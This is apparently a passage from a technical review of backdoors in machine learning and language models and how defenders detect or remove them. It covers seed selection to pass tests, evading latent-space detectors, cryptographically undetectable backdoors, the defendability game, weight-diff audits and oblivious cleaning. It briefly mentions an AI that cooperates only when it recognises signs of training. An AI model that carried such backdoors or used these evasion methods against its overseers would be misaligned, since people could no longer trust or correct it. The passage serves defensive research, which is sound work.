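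An attacker who controls the random numbers and the stopping point of training can choose among many models. In the three runs by Hu and colleagues, the same amount of poison produced backdoors of very different strength. An attacker who had only planted web pages would get one of these results and might never learn which, while one who runs the training can deliver the best of the three, or save copies of the model during a single run and pick the most suitable.

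An attacker who can run the defender's test can select models in the same way. Suppose a test catches 90% of the backdoored models from one training procedure, and the result depends on the random seed. An attacker who trains ten models then has a 65% chance that at least one passes, and training 22 models raises the chance to 90%. The 90% detection rate therefore holds only against attackers who can't run the test. Repeated attempts take little compute for fine-tuning and a great deal for pretraining.

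### What a detector's gradient reveals

A gradient measures how much a quantity would change if each number it depends on changed slightly. In ordinary training, the quantity is the model's error and the numbers are its weights. An attacker has gradient access to a detector if they can compute the gradient of the detector's score, which normally requires a working copy of the fitted detector.

For a linear probe, the gradient with respect to the activations is the probe's weight vector. It is the same for every input, so a single calculation reveals the direction the probe measures. For a Mahalanobis detector, the gradient is 2Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which varies with the input. For a deviation of a given size, the gradient is larger in directions where trusted inputs vary less, so it shows which deviations raise the detector's score most and which barely change it.

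An attacker who sees only the scores has to estimate these slopes by trial and error. With 4,096 activations, that takes about 4,096 trials for one input at one layer, and far more for a model's billions of weights. If the attacker sees only whether the alarm sounded, each trial gives less information. A defender can therefore limit what the attacker learns by keeping the fitted detector off the training machines, reporting only a pass or a fail, and restricting the number of tests.

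### A detector fixed in advance and one fitted after delivery

An attacker has only one detector to evade if it is fixed before training, whereas a detector fitted to the delivered model could take many forms. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a trigger shifts the activations by six standard deviations in one of 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe fixed in advance measures only the part of the shift that lies along its own direction. If the two directions are unrelated, that part is typically about 6/√4,096, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice. A probe fitted to triggered inputs from the delivered model would line up with the shift and measure all six standard deviations.

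Fitting that second probe requires triggered inputs, which the defender usually lacks. The defender can always refit a distance detector, but it is much less sensitive to a shift of this size. Acting after the attacker therefore helps a defender more if they have some triggers from an incident or from red teaming.

Before delivering the model, the attacker can also fit the defender's detector and test the model against it, if the defender always uses the same kind of detector, the same layer and a public set of trusted inputs. The defender keeps an advantage only through choices that the attacker cannot reproduce, such as a private set of trusted inputs or a layer picked at random.

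The defender could also check every layer, but false positives would add up. With 32 layers and a 1% false positive rate at each, about 27.5% of ordinary inputs would set off at least one alarm if the layers' errors were independent. To hold the total to 1%, the defender would have to lower each layer's rate to about 0.03%, and would miss more triggers as a result.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that leading latent-space detectors can miss harmful behaviour when the activations behind it look inconspicuous. Some probe designs held up better than others, and evading the detectors made the model worse at a complex task.

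### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (Goldwasser and colleagues) proves that for certain simple models, no efficient inspection can detect a backdoor noticeably better than guessing, even if the defender chooses the method after receiving the model. This is stronger than experimental evidence, which can show only that particular detectors failed and leaves open that a better one might succeed.

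In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the model's accuracy on as many real applications as it likes without finding the backdoor, because applications altered this way almost never occur by chance.

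The definition compares the attacker's procedure with an honest training algorithm. Training is random, so each procedure produces a range of possible models. A detector D receives one model and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

|P(D = 1 for a backdoored model) − P(D = 1 for an honest model)| is negligible.

"Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n² and so on), where n is a security parameter that the attacker can increase for larger inputs. A detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of honest models therefore catches only about 1% of backdoored ones, and its AUROC is 50%.

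Goldwasser and colleagues define several versions of undetectability according to what the detector receives. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and see outputs. Under white-box undetectability, it receives every weight and connection in the model.

Backdoored training that is "indistinguishable from honest training" can still produce different models, and an algorithm with unlimited time might tell them apart. The property also depends on which honest algorithm is used for comparison, so a client who never specified how to train the model has no standard to compare against.

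### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result concerns networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output layer, which is a linear classifier. The best-known version, Random Fourier Features, applies a cosine to each hidden unit's value. A second version uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, training data and random numbers. Kaneko's label-only theorem does not apply because the secret enters through the random numbers.

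The proof shows that a successful detector would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

1. Suppose an efficient detector could tell backdoored models from honest ones.
2. Take a batch of numbers that may be truly random or may come from the attacker.
3. Run the normal training algorithm with them. This is efficient, and it produces an honest model in one case and a backdoored model in the other.
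4. Run the detector on the model. Its answer reveals where the numbers came from, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell.

This argument applies to latent detectors because everything they do before a trigger arrives is an efficient calculation on the model. A defender can run trusted inputs, record the activations, and fit a mean, a covariance matrix or a set of clusters, but the backdoored model will still look like an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues cite the spectral methods of Tran and colleagues and of Hayase and colleagues as examples of methods that must fail. The proof also covers efficient methods that nobody has invented yet.

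The key holder can also activate the backdoor with a small change to the input. For an input with d coordinates, the trigger alters about d^ε of them, for any small positive ε the attacker chooses. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is about ten coordinates, ignoring constant factors. Naturally occurring adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, typically need a change of size √d, which is 100 here.

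The attack also makes it hard to certify that a model resists such alterations. It works with any reasonable method of training the output layer, including methods designed to make it robust, as long as valid inputs don't lie too close to the decision boundary. There may then be no efficient test that distinguishes an honest robust model from one in which every valid input has a harmful neighbour.

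### A digital signature inside the model

The black-box result covers any classifier, but the attacker has to alter the model itself. The attack uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can create and anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature, so nobody without the private key can find a difference between the two models by querying them.

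A white-box defender may notice the signature check in the network's structure, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable in general. Even after finding the check, the defender cannot generate a trigger. Seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one either, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

The same defender can still recognise triggers, because the public key is in the model. The defender can run the signature check on each input and block those that pass. The defender has then reconstructed the trigger rule but cannot create a trigger. This differs from the authentication codes in the previous section, where the key that checks a code can also create one.

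| | Random-features backdoor | Signature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Any classifier |
| What the attacker changes | Only the random numbers | The model itself |
| Undetectable to | White-box defenders | Black-box defenders |
| Assumption | Hard lattice problems (cosine) or planted clique (ReLU) | One-way functions exist |
| Can an outsider who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | Yes | No |

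In 2022, it was an open question whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable for a natural training method. In later work on finished weights, Bogdanov and colleagues describe backdoors that go further in one respect, because no algorithm can detect them, however much computing it uses.

### How far the theorem reaches

A theorem of this kind differs from a list of detectors that a backdoor has beaten, a point Goldwasser and colleagues make about earlier research on hand-made backdoors. Because existing defences missed those backdoors, that research concluded that they left no artefacts. A better defence could overturn that conclusion, but the 2022 result holds unless a hardness assumption fails or the proof contains a mistake.

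The theorem covers far fewer models, though. The white-box proof needs a hidden layer whose weights stay at their randomly set values, whereas training a language model changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive normal training. The proof also describes what happens as models grow, so it doesn't establish how much computation a detector would need for a network of a given size.

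The theorem also doesn't show that poisoned data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral filters as a sign that poisoning probably leaves evidence. These filters fail when poison is rare, but that doesn't refute the inference, since a different test might still find the poison.

The theorem also does not rule out detection at run time, because it covers only a defender who examines a model without a triggered input. The trigger in the cosine network reverses the sign of every hidden activation. In an honest network of this type, the average product of two inputs' hidden activations approximates a quantity that is always positive. Comparing a triggered input with trusted inputs close to the original, untriggered input should therefore give a clearly negative value, which a latent detector could check for.

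Such a check would not contradict the proof, because using it to expose the model before an attack would require a trigger, and making a trigger requires the key. The check would work only if the trusted inputs were similar enough to the original for the signal to exceed random error. But it shows that a backdoor can be "undetectable" in the theorem's sense and still leave an obvious trace in the activations once the attacker uses it.

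### Verifying or repeating the training

In verified training, the trainer gives the client the model and a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure. The client can check the proof with much less work than training would take. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They considered it a more serious problem that the client has to specify the training procedure in advance. A client who only rents computing power can state the algorithm and the data, but one who hires a firm for its expertise expects the firm to choose them.

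Verification also fails if it ignores the random numbers, because the random-features attacker tampers only with those and otherwise follows the prescribed algorithm exactly. The client can supply the numbers, require a proof that the trainer drew them correctly, or get them from a group of servers that generate them jointly. The last option works as long as at least one server is honest. Supplying the numbers also stops a trainer from trying many seeds and delivering the most convenient model. The client should reveal them only after the trainer has committed to the data and code, because otherwise the trainer could tailor both to the numbers.

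This defence takes almost no work for a random-features network, because the hidden layer consists of the random numbers themselves and a client who supplied them can compare the two directly. In a deep network, training overwrites the initial weights, so the client has to verify or repeat the run to confirm that the trainer used the supplied numbers. Rounding can differ between machines, so repeating even an honest run may not reproduce the weights exactly.

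If the client inspects the data and retrains on it with trusted code, the attacker no longer controls the training objective, the random numbers or the stopping point. This turns a training-control attack into a data-only one, since any poison that survives the inspection goes into the new model. That is a real gain, but the client has to pay the full cost of training, which outsourcing was meant to avoid, and the inspection may achieve little if there are only 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones.

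Further training of the delivered model takes less compute but isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every neural network has an equivalent that gradient descent leaves unchanged, and that this equivalent is only one layer deeper and a constant factor larger. A malicious trainer could deliver that version. However, a client who fine-tunes the model and finds that none of its weights move has good reason to suspect an attack and reject it.

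### Adding noise at evaluation

A client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by running the model on many slightly noisy copies of each input and averaging the outputs. If the trigger is a small change, the noisy copies of the triggered input have almost the same distribution as those of the original, so the averages must be close however the attacker built the model.

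Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. If the trigger moves the input by 0.1σ, the two averages differ by at most 0.08. If it moves the input by 3σ, they can differ by up to 1.73 out of a possible 2, so the defence guarantees little.

The client therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger can be. More noise protects against larger triggers but also blurs distinctions the model needs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that accuracy suffers little if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and the data meet a similar condition. They also warn that an attacker who learns the noise level can prepare a larger trigger, so it matters here too whether the attacker or the client acts first. The method suits images and other numerical inputs better than text, where changing one word can change the correct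 answer.

### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind these theorems. The weakest is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Proving even that would settle the P versus NP question. The results of autumn 2026 bear most directly on lattices.

The cosine result assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, has no efficient quantum algorithm. The first is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points, and the second is to find a full set of short vectors pointing in independent directions. The assumption must cover quantum algorithms even if the defender has only ordinary computers, because the proof uses a quantum step to connect the tampered numbers to lattices.

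On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n) when the number of components is fixed. This quasi-polynomial time is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. Attacking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, says in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only if quantum computers were larger than the Earth.

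This impracticality reassures people who use encryption, but it does not protect the backdoor theorem, which concerns how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. Even an impractical algorithm could refute the theorem's assumption if it ran in polynomial time on the right lattices. Anthropic's algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that it exploits an algebraic structure that generic lattices lack. Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, so it still stands.

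Anthropic also reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this and the company's other findings meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, though the evidence comes from an unsuccessful search. The panel expects the attack on structured lattices to improve soon.

*Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) describes an earlier scare over a manuscript submitted on 3 August. The manuscript claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which researchers have linked to lattices. By 15 August, critics had found errors that meant the algorithm did not run in polynomial time.

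The ReLU result depends on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a network of n people in which each pair knows each other with probability one half. Someone can plant a clique in this network by choosing a group and making all its members acquainted. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has been done if the group is much smaller than √n. With a million people, the largest group that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members, so a planted group of 200 could in principle be detected. But 200 is well below √n, which is 1,000, and nobody knows an efficient way to find groups much smaller than √n as such networks grow.

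In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) build an encryption scheme on a stronger form of this conjecture and a second assumption. They report that all known polynomial-time algorithms fail below the √n threshold, and that proofs rule out several broad families of methods. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) improves the algorithms at the threshold but not below it. It also notes that researchers have derived the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem used in the ReLU proof, from the hardness of planted clique.

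OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not overturn either assumption. The backdoor proofs need only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the refutation gives algorithms that are somewhat faster than exponential. CIRG mentions new lattice attacks that build on the refutation, but these also apply to structured lattices and take slightly less than exponential time.

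The signature result is the least exposed to new cryptographic attacks because it needs only some secure signature scheme, which exists if one-way functions do. A particular backdoor is more exposed because it depends on the scheme its maker chose. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes Anthropic's published lattice work from undisclosed discoveries that AI companies have reported to the US government. The undisclosed discoveries affect some cryptography already in use, but officials have not named the algorithms. After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. If one of the undisclosed discoveries made it possible to forge signatures in a particular scheme, outsiders could trigger any backdoor built on that scheme, and a defender could generate triggers to test for one.

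## Attackers who supply the finished weights

A customer who receives finished weights may have only the file to examine, and the 2022 undetectability theorem shows that a backdoor in some simple networks can be impossible to find this way. When somebody uses the backdoor, however, the defender also has the triggered input as evidence.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes attack and defence as a game in which the attacker may change the model in any way, with or without training data, and the defender can read the whole model. Every latent detector is a possible strategy for this defender, so the limits the paper proves on detection apply to latent detectors too.

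### The defendability game

The game uses a class of functions, such as all networks of a given architecture, that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. It has five moves.

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
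4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one.

The defender also gets random inputs from D, labelled by whichever function they received, but never sees the other function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method lets the defender win with at least that probability against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

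Suppose a firm has trained a loan model for a bank, and a randomly chosen applicant then bribes the firm. The firm alters the model to change its decision for this applicant and very few others. When the application arrives, the bank has to judge whether the decision comes from the original model or the alteration.

The game applies less directly to a trigger phrase. Suppose every document the model reads ends with a six-digit reference number, all numbers are equally common, and the draw picks one of them as the trigger. A backdoor that responds to this number changes the answer on at most one input in a million, so ε is 10⁻⁶.

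### Why the trigger comes from a random draw

Christiano and colleagues explain the order of the moves with a class of simple functions, each of which returns 1 on one input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million such functions. The distribution D gives every input the same probability.

If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at another random input. The odd behaviour at x* would then be in the original function, not the "backdoored" one. The two functions differ on only two inputs in a million. Whether defenders receive f or f*, they see a function that returns 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no detection method can do better than random guessing.

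Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f first. Suppose f returns 1 only at input a. The random trigger is almost certainly a different input, where f returns 0, so f* has to return 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The defender can reject the function whenever it returns 1 on the input they received, and this strategy fails about once in a million games.

The assumption that the trigger is drawn at random fits a supplier who could have used any of many triggers, but not one who searches a finished model for an input on which it already misbehaves and sells that knowledge. Khaddaj and colleagues found natural triggers of this kind. The second supplier has not changed the model, so there is no alteration to detect. Christiano and colleagues note that the assumption also doesn't fit the problem that led them to study backdoors, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it recognises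 signs of training. The trigger in that case is not chosen at random.

### How well the best defence can do

How well a defender can detect a backdoor depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. For the functions that output 1 on a single input, the VC dimension is one, because none of them gives two inputs the label 1. For thresholded linear probes on 4,096 activations, it is 4,097.

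Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their full proof puts the failure probability between ½(d − 1)ε and 15dε, with a ceiling of one half.

If d = 1,000 and the backdoor may change one input in a million (ε = 0.000001), dε is 0.001 and the failure probability is on the order of 0.1%. The proved constants put it between 0.05% and 1.5%. If the backdoor may change one input in a hundred, dε is 10 and the theorem gives a confidence of one half, which means that for such a class there is an attack against which no detection method does better than chance, however much computation the defender uses.

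The defence in the proof tries to predict what the original function would have returned.

1. The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the function they received. They then use a standard prediction algorithm to guess the label of the suspicious input from the batch. If the algorithm sees m − 1 examples, it errs on at most d/m of new inputs.
2. If the function is backdoored, a few labels in the batch could be false. Each input has at most an ε chance of falling where f* differs from f, so the defender keeps the batch to about 1/(5ε) inputs. The chance that it contains any false label is then at most one fifth.
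3. The defender repeats the prediction r times with fresh batches. The chance that false labels affect a quarter or more of the rounds is at most e^(−r/200).
4. If most predictions disagree with what the function returns on the suspicious input, the defender rejects.

In the example with d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each batch has 200,000 inputs and the prediction error is at most 0.5%. After 2,000 rounds, false labels have less than a 0.005% chance of affecting a quarter of the votes. The proof then guarantees a recall of at least about 98% at a false positive rate of at most 1%, using 400 million labelled inputs. More rounds would not improve these figures much, because an input that is hard to predict from one batch may be hard to predict from all of them.

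The matching attack uses a set of about 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, meaning that the class contains a function for every possible labelling of them. The attacker spreads D evenly over these inputs, picks an original function that labels them at random, and reverses only the label of x*. This changes about 0.1% of inputs, well within an allowance of 1%. A random labelling with one label reversed looks like any other random labelling, so the defender cannot tell whether the label of x* was reversed.

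### What the bound means for a large network

The bound's conditions are very hard to meet for language models. Suppose a network's VC dimension were about equal to its number of parameters, say seven billion. The guarantee of 98% recall at a 1% false positive rate would hold only if the backdoor changed the network's output on at most one input in seven trillion. Each of the 2,000 batches would need 1.4 trillion labelled inputs, and the prediction algorithm takes exponential time. If the backdoor changed the output on more than about one input in 210 billion, the proof would not guarantee better detection than guessing.

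Some triggers are rare enough for the theorem's guarantee to apply, such as a three-token phrase picked at random, which ordinary text would almost never contain. The guarantee does not cover backdoors that respond to a year, a writing style or a common word in a file path, because these affect far more inputs. Such backdoors may still be detectable, because the theorem's negative half assumes the attacker can choose the worst possible distribution and original function, and a model trained on natural text is unlikely to resemble a random labelling of a shattered set.

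A practical version of the defence would train several new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then compare their answers with the suspect model's on each new input. The trigger would almost never appear in the new models' training data, so they should not learn the backdoor. But training them could take as much compute as training a replacement for the suspect model.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs less computation. The defender draws one random function similar to the suspect function and checks whether the two agree on the input. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the suspect. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. For a network, the defender could approximate the draw by making small random changes to the weights instead of training again. Christiano and colleagues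 consider this approach more promising against real backdoors, but did not test it on a network.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The theorem puts no limit on the defender's computing time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a detection method succeeds in polynomial time whenever ε is below some threshold. The threshold shrinks polynomially as the input length grows and as the defender accepts a lower probability of failure.

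Every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. This helps against a weight supplier only if the delivered model belongs to such a class. A supplier may deliver any function a network can compute, and developers' success in training networks on natural data does not prove that an efficient algorithm can learn all of these functions.

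Efficient defence is impossible for general Boolean circuits, which combine bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator both exist. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it started from. In the proof, the original function's outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so the defender cannot predict the correct output. The attacker flips the output only at x*, and the obfuscation hides this change.

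The cosine network in the 2022 theorem could leave an obvious trace once someone used the trigger, but here a defender who has both the complete model and the trigger still does hardly better than guessing. Neural networks can imitate Boolean circuits, so a supplier who can set the weights by any means could in principle deliver such a model. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, and they point out that a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger.

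Decision trees are much easier to defend. In a tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions about its bits to a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once and count the questions on the path.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1% failure rate. Each question halves the share of inputs that get through, so a leaf 17 questions deep receives about one input in 131,000. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at least that deep. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, and each receives fewer than one input in 100,000, so false alarms occur on at most 1% of inputs.

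A defender can detect a backdoored decision tree because a tree returns a constant answer at each leaf. The original and backdoored trees disagree at x*, so they also disagree on every other input that shares its leaf in both trees. If the backdoor may change the answer on at most one input in ten billion, x* must lie in a deep leaf of at least one tree. The attacker fixed the original tree before x* was drawn at random, so x* is unlikely to lie in a deep leaf there. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, where the defender finds it.

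Christiano and colleagues call their defence for decision trees mechanistic because it looks at how the function reaches its answer. Latent detectors are based on a similar idea, that a trigger causes unusual internal processing. But an activation in a trained network has no fixed meaning comparable to a leaf's depth, which gives the exact share of inputs that reach that leaf.

An example by Thomas Read shows how a mechanistic detector can miss a trigger by checking the wrong parts. Read constructed a Boolean formula that differs from a very simple one on a single input, which serves as the trigger. On random inputs, each gate receives every combination of 0s and 1s at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that checks each gate for rare combinations would find nothing odd when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that almost no random input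 activates. By analogy, checking a network's neurons one at a time may reveal nothing even if some combination of them would expose the trigger.

### What a clean reference model adds

Two papers from May 2026 extend work on hard-to-detect backdoors to networks closer to those in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) compare certain backdoored image classifiers with a clean reference, which is the pretrained model with random noise added to its weights. They prove that no efficient inspection can reliably tell the two apart if sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard and the original model classifies with a sufficient margin. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training would not produce such a noisy reference. They use normally trained weights as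 the standard of comparison instead, and conjecture that image classifiers can hide backdoors from a defender who has no clean model.

A customer who has the original pretrained model can see that somebody has changed the weights, even if no efficient test can show whether the change is noise or a backdoor. They can then use the original instead.

In the defendability game, a defender with a copy of the original function f could win every time, even against an obfuscated circuit, by running f and the supplied function on the input and rejecting the input if the outputs differed. But real suppliers also change models for honest reasons. If fine-tuning changed the answer on 5% of ordinary inputs, this test would raise a false alarm on 5% of them. Almost any fine-tuning of a language model changes some of its wording, so the defender has to work out which differences matter.

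Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared backdoored models with their base models, using weights, activations or outputs. Their best method translates the difference in weights into a ranked list of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the first ten tokens identified the backdoor. Each type of comparison missed some backdoors, but those that the weight comparison missed were visible in activations or outputs, and vice versa. A defender with a clean base model should therefore use more than one type of comparison.

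A defender who has only the base model cannot tell how much clean fine-tuning normally changes the weights, so *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its alarm threshold using a group of clean fine-tuned models. At first, two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run. On SmolLM2, the model used to develop the method, backdoored versions scored at least 2.2 times the threshold. On Qwen, the lowest score was only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold was set from a single clean model.

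The reference also has to come from a trustworthy source. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a hash from the same untrusted source as the model shows only that the file matches what the supplier offered. A hash or signature from a trusted publisher can confirm where the file came from, but an authentic model can still contain a backdoor. If poisoned web pages planted one during pretraining, the base model and its fine-tuned version might both have it, and comparing them would show no suspicious change.

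A defender without a reference can ask an AI model to audit the file. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports such audits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the edited ones. GPT-6 Astra detected more edits but cleared none of the clean checkpoints, giving no verdict on 102 of them. A company that screens many models could not use an auditor that clears no clean ones, and it would need other checks alongside an auditor that clears 41% of edited checkpoints.

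An earlier checkpoint is more useful if the supplier also discloses how training continued. In *PoTS* (2025), a verifier starts from the weights before a training step and repeats the step with the trainer's stated settings, including the optimiser, the loss function and the random seed. To save computation, the verifier updates only selected layers, beginning with the output layer, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and those the trainer reported. If the trainer was honest, any difference should be small enough to be explained by the hardware's limited precision. The comparison can expose an undisclosed edit or a different training objective, but not poison in the disclosed data.

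### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that neutralise a backdoor without looking for it. It compares them to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of the team had also worked on the 2022 proof of undetectability.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but returns wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and has the program calculate 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = 67. The program then adds 45 and 67 to get 12. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted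 the program's answer to 7 + 5 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever enters 7 + 5 itself.

For machine learning models, Goldwasser and colleagues require the cleaned model to be essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. The defender can check the delivered model's average accuracy on a random sample. The guarantee assumes that the task's correct labels follow a suitable mathematical pattern, but it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the backdoor. For such tasks, it would therefore hold even against the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, which no algorithm can detect.

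This reverses some of the rules of the defendability game, as the table shows.

| | Defendability game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the triggering input? | Chance | The attacker |
| What labels the defender's examples? | The suspect model | The true process, in methods that use examples |
| What can the defender see? | The whole model | Only inputs and outputs |
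| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on one input | An answer, or a whole model, that the backdoor does not influence |

Goldwasser and colleagues produce a complete clean model for tasks whose labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. With inputs and labels written as +1 or −1, any function can be written as a weighted sum of products of input values. The majority of three values, for example, is

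½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier-heavy if, when it is written as a weighted sum of products of its input values, none of the non-zero coefficients is very small. Suppose each input has 100 values, the correct label is the majority of three particular ones, and the suspect model is wrong on at most 0.17% of inputs. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can find the products with large coefficients by querying the model. It finds the same four products for every model that accurate, because errors on so few inputs change each coefficient too little to alter the list. The defender then estimates the four coefficients from trusted examples and uses them to build a new model that does not depend on the attacker's choices.

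The guarantee holds only if the suspect model is very accurate. For a two-class task, its error rate must be at most (τ/12)², where τ is the size of the smallest non-zero weight. No weight can exceed 1, so the guarantee never covers a classifier that errs on more than 1/144, or 0.7%, of inputs. This excludes the tax-screening model that Goldwasser and colleagues use as an example, which is 90% accurate. For decision trees that test up to seven of 128 values on each input, τ can be as small as 1/64, and the suspect model must then make fewer than two errors per million inputs. But the method runs in polynomial time for trees of this kind, whose depth is the logarithm of the number of values. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn even some simpler functions, which depend on only a logarithmic number of the values, from random examples alone.

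For tasks with numerical answers that follow a nearly linear rule, the defender can correct one answer at a time. They pick two random points on a line through the input of interest, run the model on both, and extrapolate linearly from the results to estimate the correct answer. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so an attacker who has corrupted the model's answers on only a few inputs rarely affects either result. The defender repeats this and takes the median to remove the occasional bad estimate. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input values, and the defender needs no labelled examples.

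Extending the line magnifies small errors in the model's answers. If the rule is y = 2x + 1 and the model is correct at 0.6 but 0.01 too high at 0.8, the line gives 0.97 at 0 instead of 1. The magnification grows with the number of input values. With 100 values, the proof guarantees a corrected answer within 1 of the true value only if the model's error is at most 0.0005 on most inputs, and the attacker can still move the answer anywhere within that margin of 1. A refined version uses trusted examples to stop the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down. For polynomial rules, the defender needs more points on each line, and the magnification grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

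The method for linear rules queries the model on random inputs, while averaging uses noisy copies of the input itself. Averaging stops a small change from flipping the answer, but a supplier who wants to harm one particular taxpayer can corrupt the model's answers for that person's file and everything similar to it. The model would then give the wrong answer on all the noisy copies, whereas most of the random inputs would be far from the corrupted region.

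Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some structure in the task is necessary. If the correct labels followed no pattern, the defender could not use a suspect model's answers on some inputs to infer the right answers on others, and could do as well by collecting labelled examples and learning from scratch. They leave open whether common real-world tasks have enough structure for this approach, and whether a defender who can read the weights could do better than one who sees only outputs.

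## Which attackers language-model detectors have been tested against

Unlike a theorem, which covers every attacker who meets its conditions, an evaluation covers only the backdoors built for it. Researchers who test detectors on language models usually make the backdoored models themselves, by fine-tuning an existing model on triggered prompts paired with the response they want, so the trigger rule enters only through the labels. But many of their papers describe the attacker as a stranger who uploads a finished model, and that attacker could have tampered with the data, the training or the weights.

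### Flagging triggered inputs

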